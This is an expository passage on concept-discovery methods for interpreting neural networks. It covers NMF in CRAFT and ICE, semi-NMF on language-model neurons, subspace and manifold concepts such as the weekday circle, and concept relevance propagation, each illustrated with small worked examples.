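Suppose a new image has activations $(3,0,1)$, and we fit them with the two parts from the example. Ordinary least squares gives coefficients of $7/3$ for the wheel and $-2/3$ for the lettering, with a squared error of $4/3$. But an image can't contain a negative amount of lettering. Requiring nonnegative coefficients gives 2 for the wheel and 0 for the lettering. The squared error rises to 2, but the coefficients can now be read as amounts of each part.

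The same problem appears during training. Finding the best $U$ and $V$ together is computationally hard, but if either is fixed, finding the other is a non-negative least squares problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. Common algorithms therefore alternate between updating $U$ and updating $V$. They may settle on a solution that is not the best overall, and different runs can in principle reach different solutions.

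### Finding where a concept is

ICE gets a map of each concept directly from its coefficients. CRAFT loses the positions when it averages, so it has to work out afterwards which pixels produced a coefficient. One way is to use the derivative of $u_j$ with respect to each pixel, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a} \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

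The second factor is an ordinary derivative through the network. The first is harder because $u_j$ comes from an optimisation procedure with many steps and has no single formula.

Implicit differentiation avoids having to trace those steps. At the solution, every coefficient meets one of two conditions. Either it is positive and the error is flat in that direction, or it is zero and increasing it would not reduce the error. Except in borderline cases, a small enough change in $a$ leaves the same coefficients at zero. Differentiating the conditions then shows how the positive ones respond. If $V_S$ contains only the parts with positive coefficients, the result is

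$$\frac{\partial u_S}{\partial a} = (V_S V_S^\top)^{-1} V_S$$

For the fourth image, $(2,1,3)$, both coefficients are positive. The wheel coefficient is $(2a_1 - a_2 + a_3)/3$, so its derivatives with respect to the three channels are $2/3$, $-1/3$ and $1/3$. For the new image, $(3,0,1)$, the lettering coefficient is zero and stays zero under small changes to the activations, so the wheel coefficient is $(a_1 + a_3)/2$ and its derivatives are $1/2$, $0$ and $1/2$. The pseudo-inverse, a standard shortcut, would use the first formula for both images. Fel and colleagues reject it because it ignores the non-negativity constraints.

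They apply the same principle to the full factorization. They had to write their own solver, because the scikit-learn library doesn't return all the quantities the derivative needs. With 25 concepts, they calculate 25 sets of derivatives per image. Methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the coefficient changes can also be used, and need only a new least squares solution each time.

One example in the CRAFT paper is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. The concept map shows that the astronaut's suit triggered the second concept. The researchers chose the name "ski trousers", and the network may be detecting thick, bulky clothing in general.

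### Whether ICE ties concepts to a location

In ICE, Zhang and colleagues flatten the activations so that every position is a separate row, and all rows share one dictionary. Kůr and colleagues describe ICE in the same way, with one coefficient per concept and location. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for finding localised concepts, saying it treats grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top, but this does not follow from how ICE works.

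The factorization has no information about where a row came from. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the rows, then

$$\|PA - (PU)V\|_F^2 = \|A - UV\|_F^2$$

so moving the rows around moves their coefficients with them and leaves the dictionary unchanged. Two patches of grass with identical activations fit the dictionary equally well wherever they are. The criticism would apply to a method that put all 49 positions of an image into one long row of 100,352 numbers, because there each position would have its own columns.

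Grass at the top and bottom could still end up in different concepts if the network computes different activations for them. This can happen because their surroundings differ, or because convolutional layers pad the edges of an image with zeros. ICE's concepts would then reflect a real difference in the network. Feeding in separate crops may reduce such differences, which is a better argument for CRAFT than the argument about location. In their later comparison of methods, Fel and colleagues say only that ICE's concepts are localised because it factorises the activations before averaging. If they mean that each concept comes with a map, they are correct, and the map is often an advantage.

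### Comparison on three networks

For that comparison, Fel and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the penultimate layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes, using 16,000 images per class. The images were presumably crops, since ImageNet's training set has at most 1,300 photographs per class. Each cell lists the results for the three networks in the order above.

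| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of coefficients that are zero | Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 |
| NMF | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |
| K-means | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The study describes sparsity as the proportion of non-zero coefficients, but the numbers only make sense as the proportion of zeros. K-means gives each row exactly one non-zero coefficient, so a sparsity of 0.95 corresponds to 20 clusters.

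The constraints largely determine the order of the reconstruction errors, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. Banning negative numbers raised the error by only 0.02 or 0.03 compared with PCA. Allowing just one concept per row added another 0.09, which is most of k-means's extra error over PCA. None of the reconstructions is very close, however. If the error is the ratio of the two matrices' norms, as its name "relative $\ell_2$" suggests, NMF leaves about a third of the squared size of ResNet-50's activations unexplained ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$).

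Sparsity affects how easily a person can read the result. With PCA, every image contains some amount of every concept, positive or negative. With 20 NMF concepts, an average ResNet-50 image would have about 11 non-zero coefficients, and an EfficientNetV2 image about 6.

The out-of-distribution score measures how far a reconstruction lies from the nearest real activations. K-means does well because it replaces each row with a cluster centre, which normally lies near real examples. PCA can produce negative values, which a layer ending in a ReLU never passes to the head. This matters most when researchers remove a concept to test it. Removing $v_1$ from the second image in the worked example leaves about $(-1.40, 1.31, -0.08)$, and the head's response to such an input may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Removing an NMF part always leaves non-negative numbers, but possibly in a combination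 that no real image produces.

On the real networks, PCA's score was nearly a quarter worse than NMF's for EfficientNetV2 and ResNet-50, but only slightly worse for MobileNetV2. A further test compared the distribution of reconstructions with that of the original activations. PCA did best on ResNet-50, NMF did best on EfficientNetV2, and the two tied on MobileNetV2. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, which seems reasonable, but these figures alone do not rule out PCA. The stronger objection to PCA is that people struggle to interpret its directions.

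In the same study, the last of ResNet-50's blocks generally scored best on the metrics. This is slightly at odds with CRAFT's reason for going back to earlier layers. If late layers give all images of a class similar activations, a few vectors can reconstruct those activations more easily, but the vectors may also blend things that an analyst would want to separate. Low reconstruction error is therefore not enough reason to choose a layer.

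### A part that every image contains

PCA normally finds directions in which the data vary, so it can miss a part that is always present. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which may appear in every photograph of a dog.

If the worked example had a fourth channel that responded to heads with a value of 5 in all four images, subtracting the average would turn that column into zeros. Every PCA direction that captures any variation would then have a zero in the fourth place. The reconstruction would still be accurate because the average image contains the missing value, but no concept would represent the head. NMF does not subtract an average, so with three parts it can represent the head as $(0,0,0,1)$ with a coefficient of 5 in every image.

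This is a serious omission, because the head may well be what the network relies on most to recognise dogs. In practice the head's size and angle would vary, and PCA would probably find directions for those variations, such as "larger or smaller head". Analysing many classes together also helps, because photographs of chain saws contain no dog heads, so the presence of heads varies across the data. NMF has a milder version of the problem. If the head always appears with fur in the same proportion, NMF can combine the two into a single part, and the activations would provide no basis for separating them.

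### Activations that can be negative

NMF cannot represent a negative activation, since sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative. This limits its use in transformers, where many layers produce values of both signs. Setting the negative values to zero would make NMF possible but discard information that the head receives.

One answer is semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the entries of $V$ have either sign:

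$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ V} \|A - UV\|_F^2$$

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers.

Semi-NMF still treats an image as containing some amount of a concept or none, but its parts are harder to interpret than those of NMF because parts with negative entries can cancel. If one part is $(1,-1)$ and another is $(-1,1)$, an input with one unit of each has activations of $(0,0)$, the same as an input with neither. Parts cannot cancel in ordinary NMF because they have no negative entries.

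*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) reports the most detailed test on language models. Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and its units are called neurons. They chose semi-NMF because neuron activations are often negative. Each row of $A$ held the neuron activations for one token. To keep the parts simple, they kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each part and set the rest to zero. A concept is then a small group of neurons that tend to be active together.

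A language model described each concept from the tokens with the largest coefficients, then wrote new sentences that did or did not fit the description. More than three quarters of the concepts matched the sentences that fit better than those that did not. Amplifying a concept while the studied model wrote pushed the text towards the description, more effectively than amplifying features from sparse autoencoders did. Another language model judged the text, and its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50. The effect of amplifying a concept is better evidence than reconstruction error that the studied model uses the parts.

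Shafran and colleagues also used recursion, but in the opposite direction to CRAFT, factorising the parts into a smaller number of broader parts. In GPT-2 Small, concepts for individual weekdays merged into concepts for the middle and end of the week, and then into a general "day of the week". The weekday concepts shared a core of neurons, and each had some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. Both exceptions involved neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons slightly raised the score of "Wednesday", and Saturday's raised that of "Sunday".

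These experiments used at most 400 concepts per layer, which is small for a language model. Memory is one obstacle to using more. *DUNE* (2026), which uses semi-NMF as a baseline, limits the data to 400,000 tokens because the algorithm keeps every token's coefficients on the graphics processor during fitting. With 10,000 concepts, $U$ would have four billion entries, or 16 gigabytes at four bytes each. *DUNE* runs into this memory limit even though it uses projected gradient updates, which Shafran and colleagues suggest may be a better basis for extending the method than the update rule they used.

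Semi-NMF also keeps the squared-error objective, which weights errors in all channels equally, although the head may depend heavily on some channels and hardly at all on others. *FACE* changes the objective for ordinary NMF by fitting $U$ and $V$ so that the reconstructed activations also lead to predictions close to the network's own. A rare pattern with little effect on the squared error, such as a photographer's watermark, is then more likely to become a concept if the network relies on it.

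## Concepts with more than one dimension

Matrix factorization gives each concept a single direction. This works for a concept like a wheel, since an image can contain more or less of one, but it works less well for the day of the week, because the days form a circle.

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal angles on a circle of radius one, with Monday at $(1,0)$. Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of about 0.62 on the first axis, so their positions on that axis don't distinguish them. The second axis separates them, with values of 0.78 and $-0.78$. Some other directions give all seven days different values, but still put some days closer to a non-neighbour than to the next day. Hue has the same problem because it is also circular, with red between orange and purple.

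### When two dimensions make one concept

Any two directions span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a concept is two-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion based on whether a multi-dimensional feature is reducible, meaning that rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could vary independently, while dog breeds with one direction each would never occur together.

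The two coordinates of the weekday circle are not independent. If the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or $-0.78$, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. Real activations rarely fit exact definitions of reducibility, so Engels and colleagues measure the degree to which a feature can be reduced. One of their scores is the smallest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other.

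### Grouping activations that share a subspace

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a linear subspace, which contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of a few basis vectors. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace and a plane through it is a two-dimensional one. Like ICE, MCD takes one activation vector per position in each photograph. It then finds the concepts by sparse subspace clustering:

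1. The program writes each activation vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible, $a_i \approx \sum_{j \ne i} r_{ij} a_j$. A vector in a plane needs only two others from that plane, so the non-zero coefficients tend to link vectors in the same subspace.
2. It takes $|r_{ij}| + |r_{ji}|$ as the strength of the link between two vectors and divides them into groups with strong links inside and weak links between.
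3. It runs PCA on each group and keeps as many directions as the group's estimated dimension. These directions are the concept's basis.

Subspace clustering can group weak and strong instances of the same pattern. For example, $(1,0,1)$ and $(10,0,10)$ lie on the same line through the origin, although k-means would treat them as far apart.

Between the first two steps, the program discards outliers and recomputes the coefficients. The threshold is the 75th percentile, so it appears to drop about a quarter of the vectors. A pattern that occurs only in those vectors gets no subspace of its own, much as ACE's filters discard rare clusters.

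### Splitting an activation and a class score

Once the subspaces are fixed, MCD splits any activation $a$ into one component per concept and a remainder $a^\perp$, which is perpendicular to all of them:

$$a = a^{(1)} + a^{(2)} + \dots + a^{(n)} + a^\perp$$

If the head is linear, with weights $w$ and bias $b$ for a class, the class score splits in the same way:

$$g(a) = b + \sum_{l=1}^{n} w \cdot a^{(l)} + w \cdot a^\perp$$

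Suppose a layer has four channels and the activation vector $a = (3,4,2,1)$. A "livery" concept spans the first two channels, and a "tyre" concept is the line through $(0,1,1,0)$. Only the tyre concept can account for the 2 in the third channel, so its component is $(0,2,2,0)$. That leaves $(3,2,0,0)$ for the livery concept and $(0,0,0,1)$ as the remainder.

| | Component | Length | Contribution to the score |
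|---|---|---|---|
| Livery | $(3,2,0,0)$ | 3.6 | 1 |
| Tyre | $(0,2,2,0)$ | 2.8 | 2 |
| Remainder | $(0,0,0,1)$ | 1 | $-1$ |

The contributions and the bias add up to 2.5, exactly the score that the head computes from $a$. ICE's contributions add up only to the score of its reconstruction, whereas MCD keeps the part that its concepts don't cover as the remainder.

The split must also be unique, which requires that no subspace contain a non-zero vector that is a sum of vectors from the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two subspaces overlap, and report that this always held in their experiments. Strictly, this assumption is too weak. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at the origin, but a vector in that plane can be split among them in infinitely many ways.

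A concept's component can also depend on which other concepts the program found. Without the tyre concept, the livery component in the example would be $(3,4,0,0)$ and would contribute $-1$ instead of 1.

Exactness follows from the algebra, so it would hold equally for random subspaces. It guarantees that the explanation accounts for the whole score, but not that the pieces correspond to anything the network learned. In a related result, Kůr and colleagues prove that, with a linear head, a concept's contribution is the same whether it is measured by removing the concept, adding it to an empty representation or multiplying it by the gradient. With a non-linear head, the three results can differ.

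### Activation maps and relevance maps

MCD makes two maps for each concept. The concept activation map shows where the concept is present, measured by the length of the concept's component at each position. The concept relevance map shows where the concept raises or lowers the class score, measured by the component's dot product with $w$. In the example, livery is more strongly present than tyre but contributes half as much to the class score.

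In a photograph of a police van, MCD found five concepts that looked like windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. All five raised the score, even the building, and the two livery concepts contributed most. Only the remainder, which was mostly background, lowered it. Across the test images for ten ImageNet classes, the activation maps and the positive parts of the relevance maps had a mean correlation of 0.45, so neither map can replace the other.

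Activation maps are available at any layer, but exact relevance maps require a layer followed only by linear operations, such as averaging over positions and a linear classifier. Many convolutional networks and some vision transformers have such a layer just before the output. Earlier layers would require a linear approximation of the head, so the split of the score would no longer be exact.

### Fewer concepts, but not fewer dimensions

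Vielhaben and colleagues compared MCD with other methods on ten ImageNet classes, using the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure. To test faithfulness (whether the concepts reflect what the network relies on), they removed the image regions of one concept at a time, starting with the most relevant. They filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and measured how accuracy fell as the removed area grew.

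A steep fall in accuracy is not always a good sign, because a single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest fall. PCA came close to this, as accuracy stopped falling after its first concept was removed. Among the methods that found several relevant concepts, accuracy fell more steeply for MCD with subspace clustering than for ACE or MCD with k-means. ACE was at a disadvantage because it has no relevance scores for individual images, so the researchers had to remove its concepts in order of their TCAV scores for the class.

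To measure conciseness, they counted how many concepts each method needed to reach a completeness score of 0.5, where the concepts account for half of the squared length of $w$. The last column shows the product of the two averages, which is a rough total.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 |
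| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 |

MCD needs more dimensions in total than PCA, but groups them into about thirty times fewer concepts. This grouping may be valuable because a person can look through five sets of examples but would struggle with 147.

The baseline labelled "ICE" uses PCA, but ICE normally uses NMF, so the comparison does not show whether subspaces are better than non-negative parts. The breadth of the concepts was also judged by eye. The experiment with HU-MCD, which also groups activations by subspace, is stronger evidence that people can recognise subspace concepts.

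### Naming a subspace

An analyst can interpret a direction by looking at the inputs with the largest coefficients. For a subspace, MCD shows the inputs with the longest components, but length does not depend on which way a component points within the subspace. Every day on the weekday circle has length one, so the strongest examples would be an arbitrary mix of days. An analyst might recognise the concept "day of the week", but she could not tell from the activation map which day an input represented. She would have to plot the coordinates inside the subspace, which is easy in two dimensions but hard in 44.

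A large subspace can also absorb unrelated patterns. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which one concept covers most of the activation space. Such a concept would score well on completeness and conciseness but explain nothing.

Milder versions could arise from the clustering, which assigns each activation to one subspace. If most positions contain both wheels and lettering in varying amounts, their activations fill a plane, and the algorithm is likely to treat that plane as one concept. Engels and colleagues' criterion would split the plane into two concepts if the two amounts varied independently. MCD has no such check, but a researcher could add one.

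### Curved concepts

A subspace also describes a circle only loosely, because the plane containing the circle includes its centre and everything outside it. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) therefore lets a concept be a manifold, a surface that may curve. Its method, NLMCD, first compresses the activations with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then finds dense regions with HDBSCAN, which sets the number of clusters automatically and can label points as noise. Each activation gets a degree of membership in every cluster.

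A test of NLMCD on four vision transformers measured how often a layer's concepts matched those of an adjacent layer better than those of any other layer, as expected if representations change gradually. For the token that summarises the image, this held for 75 to 100 per cent of layers with NLMCD, 50 to 91 per cent with k-means and 16 to 33 per cent with MCD. For image patches, the gaps were smaller, k-means tied with NLMCD on two models, and PCA did best on one.

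This tests how well the concepts serve to compare layers, which was the purpose of the method, but it provides little evidence about how well they explain predictions. NLMCD labelled many activations as noise, possibly because the sample was too sparse. It also cannot split an activation exactly into parts, as MCD does, because degrees of membership in curved clusters do not add up to the activation.

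### Circles in language models

The best-known evidence for multi-dimensional concepts comes from language models. Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from three of the groups formed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups by how hard they were to reduce to lower-dimensional parts, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They found few other interpretable groups.

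They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries the information the model uses about the day.

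A model can represent the months as a circle without calculating by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8 and adds 6 to get 14, which later layers turn into February. When the researchers copied the internal representation of the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model represents the sum in several dimensions, with circles that repeat every 5 or 10 numbers but none that repeats every 12.

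*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's activation towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size.

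Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When the prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the circle's centre, rather than to an angle between the two days.

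The days thus look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They still need two dimensions, and Engels and colleagues' definition does not require continuity. Hue would be a better test of continuity, because weekdays are discrete to begin with. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 colour codes and found that the activations formed a curved bowl, with hue running around it. Moving between points on the bowl changed the probabilities of colour names smoothly. That is promising, but the weekday circle also produced smooth changes when researchers intervened close to the output, and stepwise ones when they intervened early. Gupta and colleagues leave the corresponding tests on colour to future work.

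### Several subspaces at once

Sparse subspace clustering is poorly suited to finding multidimensional concepts in language models. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, it assumes that each activation belongs to one subspace, but a token's activation may represent a weekday, a tense and a topic at once. The activation is then a sum of three components and lies in none of their subspaces, so the links the method draws between activations no longer reveal those subspaces.

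*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. The method searches for the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace, and merges subspaces that share too much information. The idea is that a subspace containing only weekdays would have many near-identical points, and mixing in half of another concept would spread them out.

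They tested this on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose roles in the model were known from earlier research. Ideally, changing one piece should have an effect in only one subspace. Their method averaged 0.71 on a measure of how concentrated the effect was, compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines.

Another approach builds subspaces into the dictionary, so that each entry is a small block of directions and only a few blocks are active at once. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested this on artificial data in which every sample was the sum of four concepts, drawn from 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes. On average, a single block recovered 77 per cent of the variation in a concept, compared with 36 per cent for a single direction from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's directions afterwards raised its figure to as much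 as 65 per cent. The artificial data match the method's assumptions, so the blocks' advantage may be smaller in real models.

These blocks all had three dimensions, which is more than a one-dimensional concept needs and may be too few for others. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks the directions a block doesn't need, so that the block's dimension can adapt to the concept. The penalty also discourages blocks from growing by absorbing unrelated patterns.

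## Tracing a prediction through channels with concept relevance propagation

Clustering, factorization and subspace methods all fit new concept vectors to a network's activations. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) instead treats each of the network's existing channels as a concept. In the notation $A \approx UV$, $V$ is the identity matrix and $U$ is $A$ itself, so there is no reconstruction error. Someone still has to work out what each channel responds to. For a single prediction, CRP also computes how much each channel contributed and which part of the image that contribution came from.

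*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) (Bach et al., 2015). LRP divides the class score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels.

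### Dividing the score among the pixels

Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose total input is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule passes it down in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

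For each unit $j$, the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j$$

This is the conservation property. It doesn't hold exactly in real networks, because a bias term adds to $z_j$ without coming from any unit below, and its share of the relevance never reaches the pixels. The fractions also become very large when $z_j$ is close to zero, so a common version called the $\varepsilon$-rule adds a small number to the denominator.

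Suppose an image has two pixels, both with the value 1. A "fur" channel computes four times the first pixel plus twice the second, which makes 6. An "eye" channel computes the first pixel plus three times the second, which makes 4. The score for "dog" is their sum, 10. LRP gives 6 to fur and 4 to eye, then passes each amount down to the pixels:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
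| Through fur | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through eye | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary heat map | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The ordinary heat map is flat, although the first pixel matters mainly for fur and the second mainly for the eye.

### Keeping one channel at a time

CRP recovers the separate rows of the table. It runs the same backward pass, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel outside a set $\theta$ to zero:

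$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, m_j \, R_j(x), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \in \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mask does not affect the forward pass, so the prediction and the values of $z_j$ stay the same. Choosing only fur gives the map $(4,2)$, and choosing only eye gives $(1,3)$. LRP already uses such a mask at the output, where the analyst selects one class, and CRP extends it to hidden layers. If the analyst chooses two channels in the same layer, their maps add up. If she chooses one channel in each of two layers, she gets only the relevance that passes through both.

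The total relevance in a channel's map measures how much the channel contributed, which can be hard to judge by looking at the map. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more than the eye, although the ordinary heat map was brightest around the eye. The eye's relevance was concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over much of the animal.

CRP's channel maps are especially useful for bird species, because ordinary heat maps highlight the head or upper body of almost every bird. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map marked the head, with its black eye and red stripe. With CRP, the most relevant channel was one that responded to dotted textures, and its map covered the bird's torso. Other channels responded to red spots and black eyes, and their maps marked the head. Each map takes about as much computation as one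 backward pass. In a user study, people detected a network's reliance on an artificial border more accurately with CRP than with single heat maps.

### A concept atlas of one image

A concept atlas combines the maps for individual channels into one picture, because comparing many separate maps is tedious. The program divides the image into regions, adds up each channel's relevance within each region, and colours the region according to the channel with the largest sum. In the two-pixel example, fur has more relevance than eye in the first pixel (4 to 1), and eye has more than fur in the second (3 to 2). The name comes from activation atlases, which arrange activations from many images on one map, whereas a concept atlas describes a single image.

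For the flicker, the atlas assigned the head to the red spot and black eye channels and most of the upper body to the dots channel. It also listed the red spot channel second in the tail, which had a red stripe that an analyst could easily have missed.

Another photograph showed a man standing in water, and the network correctly predicted "swimming trunks". The five most relevant channels in the layer responded to upper bodies, skin, hair and water, but none clearly responded to the trunks. Achtibat and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is unreliable. The result is suspicious, but a channel for trunks could have ranked sixth or lower, or the network could have detected them at another layer.

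### Examples chosen by relevance

To find out what a channel responds to, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues propose choosing the images in which the channel is most relevant, a procedure they call Relevance Maximization. For a channel with units at positions $p$, it ranks images by

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \sum_p R_p(x \mid \theta)$$

or by the largest single $R_p$. Here $\theta$ specifies the class, so the same channel can have different examples for different classes. One channel in VGG-16 is most relevant for the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The examples for each class show berries, red stripes and the red flesh on a hen's head, which makes it fairly clear that the channel detects red.

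The images that activate a channel most strongly can be very different from those in which it is most relevant, because a later layer may cancel a strong activation. Suppose the next unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. In one image $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 6$, so the output is zero and neither channel receives any relevance from it. In another, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the output is 2. The first image activates channel 1 more strongly, but the channel affects later layers only in the second. Across the units of one ResNet channel, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11.

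The images that most activate channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16, for example, show brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which the channel is most relevant are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The channel seems to respond both to cars and to coarse patterns, and the network mostly uses the coarse patterns to recognise reptiles. The channel was the second most relevant in the layer for a photograph of an alligator, with 5.1 per cent of the total absolute relevance. It ranked 27th, with 0.8 per cent, for the photograph that activated it most strongly, which showed an ambulance.

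Selecting examples by relevance also depends less than selecting them by activation on how researchers combine the positions within a channel. For one channel, the highest summed activations came from maritime scenes, while the highest maximum activations came mostly from the legs of long-haired dogs. Relevance Maximization selected maritime scenes with both the sum and the maximum. This pattern held on average across VGG-16's convolutional layers. However, the overlap between example sets is only a rough measure of quality, because two sets can show the same concept without sharing an image.

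It is best to use both kinds of example, because those chosen by relevance show how the network uses a channel on the available images, while those chosen by activation may reveal what could trigger it on unfamiliar ones. Both are limited by a narrow collection of images. In a dataset of birds, every example shows a bird, and several patterns tend to occur together. When Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet photographs to the search, the dotted texture and the red spot became easier to recognise because they also appeared on other objects.

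### What a channel is built from

The backward pass also connects channels in different layers. Summing $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ over all positions gives the relevance that channel $j$ passes to channel $i$ in the layer below. The arrows in a concept composition graph show the largest of these sums.

Channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16 seems to detect animals on branches. In a photograph of a bee-eater, much of the channel's relevance came from channels for horizontal wood, brown and knobby textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. This breakdown applies only to this photograph, and the same channel might depend on fur instead of feathers when the animal is a squirrel.

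Tracing relevance down several layers requires more than one backward pass. A single pass from channel 102 correctly divides its relevance among the channels immediately below, but further down it mixes the relevance from all of those channels. The program therefore takes each important channel in turn, masks the others in its layer, and runs another pass from there, so that each arrow belongs to one path.

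### A watermark shared by several classes

ACE's size filters would probably discard a watermark that appears on only a few photographs. CRP has no such threshold and can find a watermark from a single photograph. Achtibat and colleagues did this with an ImageNet photograph of a safe. The ordinary heat map highlighted a watermarked band across the middle of the picture, so they looked for the channels with the most relevance inside that band.

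One of them was filter 361 in a later convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network. (A filter is the set of weights that produces a channel.) The images that activated it most showed thin white lines such as whiskers and spider webs, while those in which it had the highest relevance mostly showed written characters. The researchers then searched for other classes that used the filter and found similar watermarks, often faint enough to overlook easily, on photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The filter's relevance fell on the characters, and the filter helped the network identify these classes correctly.

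To test how much the safe prediction depended on the watermark, they set the 20 most relevant filters in the band to zero one after another. Confidence in "safe" changed, but the network did not need these filters to recognise the safe. The result might be different for a photograph in which the safe is harder to see.

Deleting filter 361 could do more harm than good, because the network also uses it to recognise puma whiskers and spider web threads. Correcting it only for the classes with watermarks would be safer. A name such as "watermark filter" is misleading because the filter detects fine white lines, and whether relying on it is a shortcut depends on the class.

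### Buttons that count for opposite classes

Channels that activate together can still have different effects. Achtibat and colleagues grouped channels in another VGG-16 layer by the similarity of their activation maps. One group responded to buttons and small tiles. Within it, filters 7 and 94 seemed to represent round buttons, filter 357 the rectangular keys of a computer keyboard, and filter 446 both round and angular buttons.

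On a photograph of a remote control, all four filters activated in partly the same places. For the class "remote control", filters 7 and 94 had positive relevance, filter 357 had negative relevance, and filter 446 had almost none. On a photograph of a laptop, filter 357 instead supported the class "laptop", and the round-button filters counted against it. Filter 446 mattered for typewriter keyboards.

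This is a problem for methods that use only activations. If these channels usually rise and fall together, k-means or NMF could easily merge them into a single "button" concept with hardly any increase in reconstruction error. The merged concept would hide a distinction the network uses to tell two classes apart.

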